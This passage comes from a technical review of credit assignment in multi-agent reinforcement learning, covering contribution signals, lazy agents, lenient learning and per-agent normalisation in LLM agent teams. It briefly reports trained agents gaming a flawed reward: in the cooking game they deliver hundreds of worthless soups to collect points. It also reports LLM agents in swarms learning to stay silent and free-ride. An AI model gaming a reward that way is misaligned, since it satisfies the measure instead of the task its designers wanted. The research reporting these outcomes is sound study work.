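The split also shows how accurate a contribution estimate has to be. Suppose the trainer in the 0/1 game can only estimate the teammates' total, with an independent error of variance s². Using the estimate adds s²/4 to the variance of the update and removes (n − 1)/16, so it helps when s² is below (n − 1)/4. The error's standard deviation must therefore be under 0.71 in a team of three and under 1.5 in a team of ten, so a crude estimate is more likely to help in a large team.

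### Three agents: lower noise but no better training

Ben-Gal and Tong tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Each agent had its own instructions and LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The agents wrote four answers to each problem, a router picked one agent's answer from each round, and the program graded only those.

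Because the other answers had no grades, the trainer had to estimate what they would have earned. The standard method predicts each answer's reward and, when the router picks an answer, corrects that prediction by its error divided by the probability of the pick. This keeps the estimate right on average, but if the router picks an agent only 2% of the time, the correction multiplies the error by 50. As the router became more confident during training, the estimate's variance grew from 1.9 times that of the team reward after 25 updates to 15.4 times after 150. An exact contribution, calculated by grading every answer, would have had 0.26 and 0.48 times the team reward's variance at those two points.

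Ben-Gal and Tong then designed a hybrid signal that leaves this division out of the baseline. It predicts whether an answer is correct from the share of other answers to the same problem that reach the same number. Its variance was 0.66 times that of team reward after 25 updates and 0.80 times after 150. This ratio depended heavily on the prediction method. Overall, it was 0.73 with eleven other answers to compare, 1.09 with only two, and 1.10 with the router's own learned predictions, so the hybrid was slightly noisier than team reward in the last two cases.

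The result also reversed under GRPO. When the signals were divided by their standard deviation within each group, the hybrid had 1.92 times the variance of team reward. Limiting the length of each gradient, another common precaution, gave a ratio of 1.61. Ben-Gal and Tong explain that both steps fix the scale of an update, so they enlarge a signal that was small because it varied little. A contribution signal with lower variance therefore may not produce updates with lower variance under GRPO.

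Lower noise did not improve training with three agents. Over seven runs per signal, average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with team reward, 3.3 with the hybrid and 3.4 with the standard estimate. None of the differences between signals was clear. After the first five runs, the hybrid had led the standard estimate by 2.9 points (p = 0.007), but the lead disappeared after two more runs, which Ben-Gal and Tong had planned in advance. In one of those two runs, an agent trained on the hybrid signal collapsed.

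### Nine agents: a contribution signal helps

For larger teams, Ben-Gal and Tong switched to a router that picks agents uniformly at random. With nine agents, each pick has a probability of 1/9, so the standard estimate never divides by a very small probability. They combined that estimate with the agreement-based predictions and measured the noise in the result before training. For one of the roles, the variance relative to team reward was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine.

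A simple calculation predicts most of this trend. If the answers are independent and equally likely to be correct, the variance of an exact contribution should be 1/(n(n − 1)) times that of team reward, a ratio of 0.17, 0.03 and 0.01 for the three team sizes. Ben-Gal and Tong measured ratios of 0.16, 0.04 and 0.02 for the exact contribution. The usable estimate was noisier because it relied on guesses for the missing grades.

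Ben-Gal and Tong compared training signals within each team. Each team had nine agents, three of them untrained and the other six split into three copies of each of two roles. The copies of a role started with identical weights and saw the same problems, picks and rewards, but one learned from team reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the contribution estimate. This design cancels much of the luck that makes separate runs hard to compare. They trained 21 such teams for 500 updates at five learning rates, and counted a copy as collapsed if its accuracy ended more than 5 points below where it started.

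| Learning rate | Change in accuracy, in points: team reward / winner-take-all / contribution | Collapsed copies, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 / +2.1 / +4.6 | 0 / 0 / 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 / +6.5 / +4.9 | 0 / 0 / 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 / +2.4 / +8.3 | 4 / 1 / 0 of 10 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 / −10.9 / −7.5 | 6 / 3 / 3 of 6 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 / −56.0 / −49.7 | 6 / 6 / 5 of 6 |

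At the three lowest learning rates, chosen for the main test before training began, the contribution signal beat team reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). Part of that advantage comes from tolerating a higher learning rate. At a rate of 0.00002, 4 of 10 copies collapsed with team reward and none collapsed with the contribution signal. With each signal at its own best rate, the contribution signal gained 5.5 points more than team reward, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

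The contribution signal did not clearly beat winner-take-all. It did better in 21 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.071), but at a learning rate of 0.00001 winner-take-all had the larger average gain. The random router favours winner-take-all because it removes the bias. For one role, the winner-take-all updates also had about 0.3 times the variance of those from team reward. The experiment therefore supports rewarding only the selected agent when selection is random, but it doesn't test the concern that agents will learn to appeal to a selector.

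Few teams would deploy answers at random. Ben-Gal and Tong also measured noise with a router that favoured the most common answer, and the contribution signal still had only 0.16 to 0.20 times the variance of team reward. With a learned router and six agents, however, the ratio was 0.93 after 150 updates, so the contribution signal had lost almost all of its advantage. They didn't train nine-agent teams with either router, and the agents in their experiments never read each other's work.

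### Team or individual reward in swarms that communicate

In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do read each other's messages. Their swarms consist of identical copies of one small language model with no assigned roles. Each agent works at its own pace and can message its teammates at any time. Jha and colleagues trained the copies, which share weights, in teams of four, with eight attempts at each problem.

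Under team reward, every agent received 1 if at least one of them succeeded, minus up to 0.25 for the text the team generated. Under individual reward, each agent was rewarded only for its own success, with the same deduction. The problems, number of attempts and messaging tools were the same in both cases.

In the first task, each of four agents received a private number between 1 and 99, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted all four numbers in order. In the second, the agents searched separate copies of a maze with 27 dead ends, one of which was the exit. For the maze, the agents first learned from scripted demonstrations in which teammates announced which branch they were searching and reported which branches they had finished.

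| Success on new problems | Before reinforcement learning | Team reward | Individual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining private numbers | 1.6% | 93.2% | 12.5% |
| Searching the maze | 84.9% | 89.6% | 90.6% |

In the number task, an agent's message helps only its teammates. Late in training under individual reward, agents that never sent a message gave a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent at least one. Individual reward compared all 32 agents working on a problem, so it favoured the silent ones, even though their teams succeeded 6.1 percentage points less often. Of the teams that failed in the second half of training, 74% had at least one agent that never sent a message.

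Jha and colleagues call this a social dilemma, since each agent does better by waiting for the others to share first. But the agents don't seem to have planned to free-ride. The silent agents mentioned reward or credit in their written reasoning in only 1% of turns, and in 47% they intended to send their number. Many received a teammate's message before sending their own, turned to their inbox and never went back to sending it. Training can produce free-riding that no agent intends by rewarding habits that happen to keep agents quiet.

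Free-riding is more often a complaint about team reward, because an agent is rewarded even if it does nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, lists it as a problem that one team-reward version of GRPO doesn't directly address. In the number task, though, team reward reduced free-riding. By the end, each agent was broadcasting its number about once, and the team had come to share the messaging almost equally. It helped that every agent held something essential, because an agent with nothing unique to offer would have had much less reason to contribute.

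In the maze, the two rewards did about equally well. The episode ended when one agent reached the exit, so individual reward went to at most one agent per team. An agent could get it only by finding the exit, which was also what the team needed. Messages were still useful, since teams trained without them succeeded only 70.3% of the time, but the agents had already learned from the demonstrations to send them, and the messages changed little during reinforcement learning. A report about a finished branch mainly helps the teammate who reads it, so longer training with individual reward might have led agents to stop sending such reports.

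Jha and colleagues trained each version only once and used their six random seeds only for evaluation, so the results don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs. The 81-point gap in the number task is hard to explain by chance, particularly given such a clear mechanism, but the one-point gap in the maze is very little evidence about which reward is better for search.

### A rule for choosing

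The choice depends mainly on whether an agent can increase its own reward without helping the team. If it can, every agent should receive the team reward, or a contribution signal that gives the same update on average. This applies to any team in which a selector reads the answers before choosing one, or in which some useful work consists of helping a teammate. Examples include teams with planners, checkers or agents that hold private information.

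Rewarding only the agent whose work was used is reasonable when an agent's output can't influence which agent is selected and the agent can't help or hinder the others. Both conditions hold when the selection is made at random among agents that work separately. In that case, rewarding only the selected agent is also likely to be less noisy than team reward.

For a team of three or four, team reward with a good baseline is the sensible default. Nothing in these experiments shows a contribution signal improving training at that size. With nine agents there is good evidence that it can, though from one model and one set of maths problems. Between those sizes, and for other kinds of team, the trainer can fall back on the earlier test of comparing both signals on the same attempts. A variance ratio of about 0.7 brought no benefit in Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments, and a ratio of about 0.1 did.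 The comparison should include whatever standardisation and gradient limits the real training will use, because those reversed the result under GRPO. (Normalising each agent's advantages separately is another option, covered later.)

If a contribution signal needs extra attempts, it also has to reduce variance more than averaging over extra ordinary attempts would. Doubling the number of independent attempts halves the variance of the average update, so a signal that doubles the compute used in training has to cut the variance by more than half to be worth using.

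## How exploration and misplaced rewards make an agent passive

An agent can become passive even when its updates are correct on average and nearly free of noise. Each update depends on how well an action works with the agent's current skill and its teammates' current behaviour. Early in training both are poor, so an action that a trained team would rely on can lower the score, and the agent may stop trying it before it becomes useful. Designers can also cause passivity by rewarding a joint step but crediting only the agent that completes it.

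### The weaker player stops shooting

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, named this the "lazy agent" problem. They saw it when a single learner chose the actions of two agents. After one agent learned something useful, the other's exploration interfered with it and lowered the team reward, so the second agent learned to do little. They give the example, credited to a 2016 thesis by Hausknecht, of a two-player football team rewarded for goals. Once one player shoots better than the other, the weaker player's shots have worse results on average, so it learns not to shoot.

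This is hard to prevent because passing can be the better choice until the weaker player improves. As an invented example, suppose the stronger player scores with 30% of its shots and the weaker with 10%. If the weaker player passes, the stronger one gets to shoot half the time, so a pass is worth 0.15 goals and a shot only 0.10. For now, the weaker player should pass. But if practice would raise its scoring rate to 25%, a team whose weaker player gives up shooting loses 0.10 goals on every later chance. Better credit assignment doesn't help, because a shot today really is worth 0.05 fewer goals than a pass. The player has to keep shooting for a while even though the team scores less, for example in practice episodes that rule out passing.

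Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao (2023) use "laziness" differently in *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, where they train simulated vehicles to provoke crashes with a self-driving car. They mean that badly behaved agents collect a shared reward that their teammates earned. An agent receives this reward whether or not it acts, so on average the reward doesn't push it towards idleness, whereas the weaker footballer does get such a push.

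Sunehag and colleagues attribute the problem to partial observability, where each agent sees only part of the situation. But agents can also abandon a good action in a game with nothing to observe.

### The climbing game

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied a game in which two agents simultaneously pick one of three actions each, and both receive the reward shown here. The last column averages each row, which gives agent 1's expected reward for that action when its partner picks at random.

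| | Agent 2 picks a | Agent 2 picks b | Agent 2 picks c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Agent 1 picks b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| Agent 1 picks c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

The best result, 11, requires both agents to pick a. But when agent 2 picks at random, a gives agent 1 the lowest average reward and c the highest, even though c never gives agent 1 more than 5. Agent 2's column averages for a, b and c are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so it also prefers c.

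These averages change as agent 2 picks action *a* more often. If agent 2 picks *a* with probability *q*, and *b* and *c* equally often otherwise, then *a* is worth 26*q* − 15 to agent 1 and *c* is worth 2.5 − 2.5*q*. Agent 1 does better with *a* than with *c* only if *q* is above 0.61. A partner choosing at random picks *a* one third of the time, and neither agent has a reason to pick it more often until the other does.

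Claus and Boutilier trained the agents with Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. The agents first settled on c together, for a reward of 5. Agent 1 then found that b earned 6 while agent 2 kept picking c, and agent 2 followed it to b, which raised the reward to 7. They stayed there because a switch to a by either agent alone would drop the reward to −30. Claus and Boutilier argue that such learners almost surely reach a pair of actions that neither agent can improve on alone, but it need not be the best pair.

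More information made little difference. Some of the agents could see their partner's actions and kept a separate estimate for every combination of actions, so they could learn that a reward of 11 was available. But they still chose their own actions by averaging those estimates over what the partner had been doing. Policy-gradient agents have the same problem, since their updates also average over the partner's current behaviour.

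### Forgiving the partner's mistakes

Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call the trap in the climbing game relative overgeneralization, in which agents prefer an action that does tolerably well with many partner actions over one that does best with the right partner action. Lenient learning, which researchers had applied to simple repeated games by 2006, counters this by ignoring most low rewards at first and counting more of them as training continues.

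In Wei and Luke's version, each action has an estimated value and a temperature, T. A reward at or above the estimate always updates it. A lower reward updates it only with probability

1 − e^(−1/(θT))

where a larger θ makes the agent more lenient. T starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent picks the action. With θ = 1, the agent counts about 2% of low rewards at the start and 39% after it has picked the action 640 times. For the climbing game Wei and Luke set θ to ten million, which keeps the figure below 1% for the first 3,000 picks.

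They compared this with ordinary Q-learning and with an optimistic method that never lowers an estimate, tuning each method for each game. They also tried a noisy version of the game with the same average rewards.

| Runs that found the best pair, out of 10,000 | Fixed rewards | Noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,763 |
| Never lowers an estimate | 10,000 | 3,874 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,016 |

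Pure optimism is enough when rewards are fixed. In the noisy game, two agents that both pick b get 14 or 0 with equal probability, while two that both pick a get 10 or 12. An agent that tracks only the highest reward from each action therefore prefers b, even though b averages only 7. Lenient agents avoid most of these errors because they eventually start averaging their rewards.

Leniency has several drawbacks. Wei and Luke acknowledge that their method often converges more slowly than less lenient ones. It is also sensitive to the starting estimates. If these are higher than any real reward, the agent treats every result as bad and ignores it. In the climbing game, success dropped quickly once the starting estimates rose above 10. Most importantly for a trainer with one passive agent, both agents have to be lenient. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient agent with an ordinary Q-learner left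 at its default settings, only 27 of 10,000 runs found the best pair of actions.

Leniency also works with neural networks, but it takes time there too. In *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer and Bloembergen, 2018), two agents carried an object to one of two drop zones. One zone always gave a reward of 0.8, and the other gave either 1 or 0.4, averaging 0.76. With well-chosen settings, 39 of 40 runs ended at the better zone. Slowing the loss of leniency raised this to 40 of 40 but added about 1.67 million steps to each run, which is a lot for one more success. An optimistic method that lowers its estimates more slowly than it raises them succeeded in 17 of 40 runs.

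### When effort pays only if the partner also makes it

A simpler game shows how an agent becomes passive under the policy-gradient updates used in most current training. Suppose the team earns 1 if both agents act and 0 otherwise, and each agent pays 0.2 for acting. Agent 1 acts with probability p₁ and agent 2 with probability p₂, so agent 1's expected reward is

p₁p₂ − 0.2p₁

A logistic policy has one parameter, the logit, which equals ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)). A small change in the logit changes p₁ by p₁(1 − p₁) times as much. The slope of the expected reward with respect to p₁ is p₂ − 0.2, and multiplying the two gives

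gradient for agent 1 = p₁(1 − p₁)(p₂ − 0.2)

Each agent learns to act more if its partner acts more than 20% of the time, and to act less otherwise. The result is the same if the team reward includes both agents' costs, because agent 1's choice doesn't affect agent 2's cost. The passivity here therefore doesn't come from selfishness or from a poor estimate of contribution.

The game has two stable outcomes. Either both agents always act and the team earns 0.6 after costs, or neither acts and the team earns nothing. If the agents start with the same probability of acting, both learn to act when it is above 0.2 and become passive when it is below. If one starts higher, the other can start somewhat lower. With exact updates and equal learning rates, an agent whose partner starts at 0.5 must start above about 0.076 for both to learn to act. If the agent starts at 0.05, its partner stops acting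 before the agent has learned to act, and both end up passive.

Recovery is slow even with an ideal partner, because the gradient includes the factor p₁(1 − p₁). When p₂ = 1, the gradient is 0.2 at p₁ = 0.5 but only 0.0079 at p₁ = 0.01, about 25 times smaller. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that starts at 0.01 needs about 1,350 average updates to reach 0.5, and about 94% of those are needed just to reach 0.2. Starting from 0.001 takes almost ten times as long.

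GRPO has the same problem. If an agent acts in 1% of attempts, it doesn't act at all in 92% of groups of eight. If its partner always acts, every attempt in those groups earns the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from them. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the updates from the other groups larger, but only narrows the 25-fold gap to about 18-fold.

Imitation gets an agent out of passivity faster than reward does. If the trainer shows the agent examples of acting and raises their probability directly, the gradient is 1 − p₁, which is 0.99 at p₁ = 0.01. That is 125 times the reward gradient, because the agent doesn't have to happen to act first. This may be why demonstrations are a useful first stage for behaviour that is rewarded only when teammates respond to it, such as the maze reports in Jha and colleagues' swarms.

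Another common precaution is an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the policy spread over several actions. In this game, adding 0.06 times the policy's entropy to each agent's reward leads both agents to act almost all the time, from any starting point. The bonus works because it pulls a passive agent towards acting half the time, which is above the tipping point of 0.2.

The same bonus can fail in the climbing game. It pushes each agent towards picking action a a third of the time, but its partner needs that figure to be 61% before a is worth picking. More exploration helps only if a partner acting at random makes the right choice often enough for the right action to be worthwhile.

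Larger teams often fail this test. If all n agents must act to earn the reward, agent 1 benefits from acting only when the chance that all the others act is above 0.2. If every agent acts with the same probability, that probability must exceed 0.2 in a team of two, 0.67 in a team of five and 0.84 in a team of ten. Agents that start by acting half the time will learn to act in a team of three but learn to stop in a team of four or more.

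A trainer can test for this trap by pairing the passive agent with partners that reliably do their part, such as scripted ones, and making the agent act. If acting raises the team's score, the action is good and only seemed bad because of the original partners. Training the agent with the reliable partners, starting with some demonstrations, should then bring it past the tipping point before the original partners return.

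### Credit for the chef who adds the onion

In the effort game, both agents receive the point they earn together. Suppose agent 1 receives only a share s of it but still pays the full cost of acting. Its gradient becomes

p₁(1 − p₁)(s·p₂ − 0.2)

and the tipping point rises to 0.2/s. With half the point, agent 1 needs a partner that acts more than 40% of the time, and with a quarter it needs one that acts more than 80% of the time. If agent 2 gets the whole point, agent 1 learns to stop whatever its partner does.

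*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* tested a similar change in the cooking game described earlier, where the supplier passes ingredients across a counter for the cook to put in the pot. Delivering a three-onion soup earns a reward of 20, split equally between the chefs. Because untrained chefs almost never deliver a soup, the designers added intermediate rewards for steps such as putting an ingredient in the pot.

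One version of the reward gave 6 points for each useful ingredient the cook put in the pot, 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. Giving all 6 to the cook kept the team's total the same, but the supplier then mostly stopped providing ingredients, and the change cut the average return over five training runs by 68 points, to almost nothing. With a simpler, handwritten reward, the return was 65.6 when the chefs shared the intermediate credit and again close to zero when only the chef who acted received it.

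The 6/0 split records more precisely who performed the step, since the cook put the onion in the pot, but it measures contribution poorly. Without the supplier there would have been no onion, so the supplier's contribution to that step, compared with supplying nothing, was also the full 6 points. The game has no penalty for passing an onion, so the supplier's gradient was probably close to zero rather than negative. The supplier's main incentive to keep passing onions was its half of the delivery reward. The team hardly ever delivered a valid soup, so individual credit left the supplier starved of reward even though the rest of the task depended on it.

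The game's built-in rewards had a second fault, which a designer could reasonably have mistaken for the only one. They gave the cook 5 points for picking up any cooked soup, including soups that no customer had ordered. In 150 test episodes, agents trained on these rewards delivered 407 soups, all worthless, and 386 of them contained a single onion. In a trial run that penalised worthless soups, the bad deliveries stopped but the return was still 0. A further version shared the credit for useful ingredients and added a small penalty for picking up a dish too early, and its return was 110.7. These trials used one random seed each, so the comparison over five runs is stronger evidence that sharing the credit mattered.

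The effect depends on the training method. In this study, each chef learned from its own reward. If every agent were instead trained on the sum of the rewards, a 4.5/1.5 split would be no different from a 6/0 split, because both total 6. The study had only two agents, and it doesn't show how small a share would have kept the supplier working. When agents are trained on individual rewards, a sensible check is to list every agent that each rewarded step required and confirm that each one gets some of the credit.

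### Exploration under one shared policy

When identical agents all use the same network, one can't learn to do everything while another learns to do nothing. Sunehag and colleagues recommend sharing weights partly for this reason. But the whole team can still become passive, and every agent's exploration affects the shared network.

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained a single Q-learning network for 900 agents on a grid. Each agent repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0, but when an agent defects against a cooperator, the defector earns more than 1 and the cooperator earns less than 0. Weng and Lee varied how randomly the agents acted during training, then tested every network with learning switched off and the same low level of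 randomness.

The more the agents had explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards, even when the payoffs were the same. The difference between the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero. Training remained stable and the estimates stayed within a normal range, so an ordinary check for divergence would have found nothing wrong. The pattern held over 30 random seeds per setting and on grids of up to 2,500 agents.

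Weng and Lee suggest that the network's observations were ambiguous. Each agent observed only its own last action and those of its neighbours, so four cooperating neighbours might be a stable group or an accident of exploration. When the network also received the current exploration level and the stage of training, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. Adding the exploration level alone did not prevent the fall. The improvement with both inputs supports their explanation, although the inputs could have helped in other ways.

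Weng and Lee's evidence for splitting up the network is weaker. They report that cooperation was less sensitive to exploration with ten separate networks, each serving 90 agents. But those agents cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee set the threshold for collapse at 15% cooperation for the separate networks and 55% for the shared one. This evidence gives a trainer who wants more cooperation little reason to split the network.

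The Prisoner's Dilemma also differs from a team with one shared reward because each agent received its own payoff and could gain by exploiting its neighbours. Low cooperation there may therefore partly reflect a real conflict of interest. The finding most likely to carry over to a cooperative team is that heavy exploration by many agents can erase the estimated difference between a useful action and a useless one without visibly changing the training curves. Trainers can check for this by recording, at each checkpoint, the gap between the network's estimates for acting and idling in situations where acting is known to help.

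## How one agent's bad signal destabilises the whole team

A starved agent can spoil the training of teammates whose learning signals are good. Noise or a misplaced reward changes the starved agent's behaviour, its teammates adapt, and the team ends up in different situations from those it learned in. Each agent's estimates of the value of its actions may then be wrong, because it learned them when the team behaved differently.

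### How the damage spreads

Suppose a verifier decides whether a search agent should look something up or the team should answer from memory. In this invented example, the team is right 60% of the time after a search and 40% without one, and the verifier calls for a search in 90% of attempts. Then an oversized update damages the search agent, and success after a search falls to 30%. Searching is now worse than answering from memory, so the verifier learns to stop calling for it. That is the right response to a damaged search agent, but it removes the training attempts the agent needs to recover. Once the verifier calls for a search in only 5% of attempts, 77% of groups of five attempts contain no search.

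The other agents' value estimates also go out of date. The bad update immediately cuts the team's success rate from 58% to 31%. A critic that still predicts 58% gives every action an average advantage of −0.27, including those of an answer agent that is doing its job well. If the prediction serves only as a baseline, the error adds noise, raising the mean squared advantage from 0.21 to 0.29. An outdated estimate for a particular action does more harm. If a Q-learning verifier still values searching at 60%, it will keep calling the search agent even though that lowers the team's score.

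*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys this problem. Teammates are part of each agent's environment, so the environment changes as they learn, and the agents may keep adapting to each other indefinitely. Many Q-learning systems also train repeatedly on stored episodes. According to *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), these episodes confuse agents once their teammates have changed. GRPO avoids outdated critics because it computes a new baseline from each group, but the verifier in the example would still stop calling the search agent.

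One way to break the loop is to freeze some agents while the others learn. *HiMAC* (2026) trains a planner and an executor in alternating phases, so that neither has to adapt to a partner that is changing at the same time. However, *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that training takes longer when only one agent learns at a time.

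### Four patterns on a training curve

| Pattern | Team's score during training | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learning | Still rising, but later or less steeply than in a comparable run | More training keeps raising it |
| Stable but poor outcome | Flat, below a result the team could reach | More training changes nothing, but a better combination of actions scores higher |
| Oscillation | Rises and falls repeatedly | The agents' action counts swing too |
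| Collapse | Falls from its peak and stays down | The drop is larger than chance and appears on fresh test problems |

An agent can learn slowly because its reward depends on what other agents do first. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) describes a game in which an agent can earn a reward only if all the agents before it choose action 1. If each of them does so half the time, the fifth agent's choice matters in only one episode in 16. The first agents improve while the later ones barely change and then hold back the team.

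Precautions against instability can also slow learning. *SAT* (2026) bounds the harm that agents do to each other when they update in turn. One part of the bound grows with the sum of √δ over the agents, where δ is the limit on how far each agent's policy may move in one update, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). To keep that sum the same as for a single agent, each agent in a team of ten needs a limit 100 times smaller.

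A stable but poor outcome is easy to mistake for success because its reward curve is smooth. The pair of agents that settled on a reward of 7 in the climbing game, when 11 was available, would produce such a curve.

*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) gives a game in which oscillation can start even when both agents have exact information. Each agent picks 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if the picks differ, 0 if both are 0 and −1 if both are 1. If agent 2 picks 0 with probability q, the team's expected reward is 2(1 − q) if agent 1 picks 0 and 3q − 1 if it picks 1, so agent 1 should pick 1 whenever q is above 0.6. Suppose both agents start out picking 0 with probability above 0.6 and switch to their best reply at the same moment. Both then pick 1, and the team earns −1. If they keep updating this way, both switch to 0, then back to 1, and the reward alternates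 between 0 and −1 without reaching 2.

Zhong and colleagues propose updating one agent at a time, which fixes this. Agent 1 switches to 1, agent 2 takes this into account and stays at 0, and the team earns 2. In this game, small simultaneous steps also work unless the agents start out identical, because any difference grows until they settle on different picks.

Averaging over training runs can hide an oscillation. If half the runs are at −1 while the other half are at 0, the average curve is flat at −0.5. Testing after every second update would hide it too.

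Collapse needs a careful definition because every run has a best checkpoint, and later ones usually look worse. If 30 checkpoints are equally good but chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will look about 2 points too good on average. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore require a statistically significant drop from the best checkpoint to the last. On maths problems, they also choose the best checkpoint using half of the problems and measure the drop on the other half.

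In the worst collapses, learning stops altogether. *CIGPO* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which every output came to break the required format. All attempts received the same penalty of −2, so every advantage was 0 and so was the policy loss. A trainer who looked only at the loss could have thought that the model had finished learning. (Some of Ben-Gal and Tong's nine-agent copies also collapsed, and so did the reward in ReMA, a system covered later with agents that take turns.)

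### Dr. MAS: a separate baseline for each agent

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces one source of instability to the baseline GRPO gives a team. Every agent that acted in an attempt gets the same advantage, (R − μ)/σ, where R is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards across the whole group of attempts. But some agents act in only a few attempts, and the rewards for those may be unusually high or low.

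Let μₖ and σₖ² be the mean and variance of the reward over agent k's own outputs. If the agent acts twice in one attempt, that attempt's reward counts twice. The update from one output is z(R − μ)/σ, where z is the output's gradient, and its average squared length is

average of |z|² × (R − μ)² / σ²

If the length of z is unrelated to the reward, this equals the average of |z|² multiplied by the average of (R − μ)²/σ². To find the second average, write R − μ as (R − μₖ) + (μₖ − μ) and square it. The cross term, 2(R − μₖ)(μₖ − μ), averages zero because R − μₖ does. This leaves

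factor = (σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

The factor is 1 for an agent that acts once in every attempt. It rises when the rewards in the agent's own attempts vary more than the group's or have an average far from the group's. The outdated critic in the earlier example added noise in the same way, through the squared gap between the baseline and the true mean. If gradient length and reward are related, the exact result also includes a covariance term, which Feng and colleagues expect to be much smaller.

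Their remedy is to replace μ and σ with μₖ and σₖ, which makes the factor 1. This change requires no extra attempts and no estimate of each agent's contribution.

### When the checker acts only in the failed attempt

Suppose seven of eight attempts at a problem succeed, and the solver calls a checker only in the one that fails. The group's mean reward is 7/8 and its variance is 7/64. The checker's own mean and variance are both 0, so

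factor = (0 + (7/8)²) / (7/64) = 7

The checker's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65. The solver probably called the checker because the attempt was already going badly, yet the update makes whatever the checker wrote less likely, penalising it for the difficulty of the case.

Over many such calls, this blame roughly cancels out. The gap between the two means doesn't depend on what the checker writes, so it adds noise to the checker's updates without biasing their average direction. But an agent that rarely acts has few updates over which this noise can average out.

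Per-agent normalisation removes the spike, but the checker still learns nothing. Its only reward equals its own mean, so the advantage is 0. (Its standard deviation is 0 as well, and the algorithm adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.)

The method helps more when the agent's rewards differ. Suppose the solver calls the checker in three of the eight attempts. One of those three succeeds, as do all five attempts without the checker. With the group baseline, the checker's advantages are +0.58 for the success and −1.73 for each failure. With its own baseline, they are +1.41 and −0.71. The checker's own baseline compares its outputs only with each other, so it no longer penalises the checker for working on harder attempts.

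### The maths and search experiments

Feng and colleagues tested two kinds of team. In the maths team, a solver proposed an answer and a verifier accepted it or asked for another, for up to two rounds. In the search team, a verifier decided whether the team had enough information and then called a search agent or an answer agent, for up to four turns. The maths team made eight attempts at each problem during training and the search team made five. In half of the settings the agents shared one model, and in the other half each had its own copy.

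The table gives the average accuracy over 16 answers to each question, averaged over six maths benchmarks or seven search benchmarks.

| Task, model and weights | Single agent, GRPO | Team, GRPO | Team, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B, shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B, separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B, shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B, separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
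| Search, Qwen2.5-3B, shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B, separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B, shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B, separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Feng and colleagues report overall gains of 5.6% on maths and 15.2% on search, as percentages of the GRPO scores. In percentage points, the average gains were about 3.2 on maths and 5.3 on search.

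One collapsed run, in the last row, accounts for three quarters of the search gain. In the other three search settings, Dr. MAS gained an average of 1.8 points. The team that collapsed had three separate 7B models. Under GRPO, it stopped calling its search agent and scored 14 points lower than a single agent on the same task. The search agent's gradient norm rose above 80 and then became NaN, the value software returns for an invalid calculation. With Dr. MAS, the gradients stayed fairly small and the team scored 43.8.

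The gains outside that run are modest but consistent, with Dr. MAS having the higher average in all eight settings. Adding it to GSPO, a relative of GRPO, also raised the score of the separate 3B search models from 34.0 to 37.1. Feng and colleagues report one score per setting, without a range over random seeds, so the size of any single gain is uncertain.

### What caused the collapse

Feng and colleagues also trained the team of separate 7B models with each half of the remedy alone. The average score was 28.0 with GRPO, 39.1 with each agent's own mean, 42.9 with its own standard deviation and 43.8 with both. All three changes to the normalisation prevented the low score, which is good evidence that the normalisation mattered.

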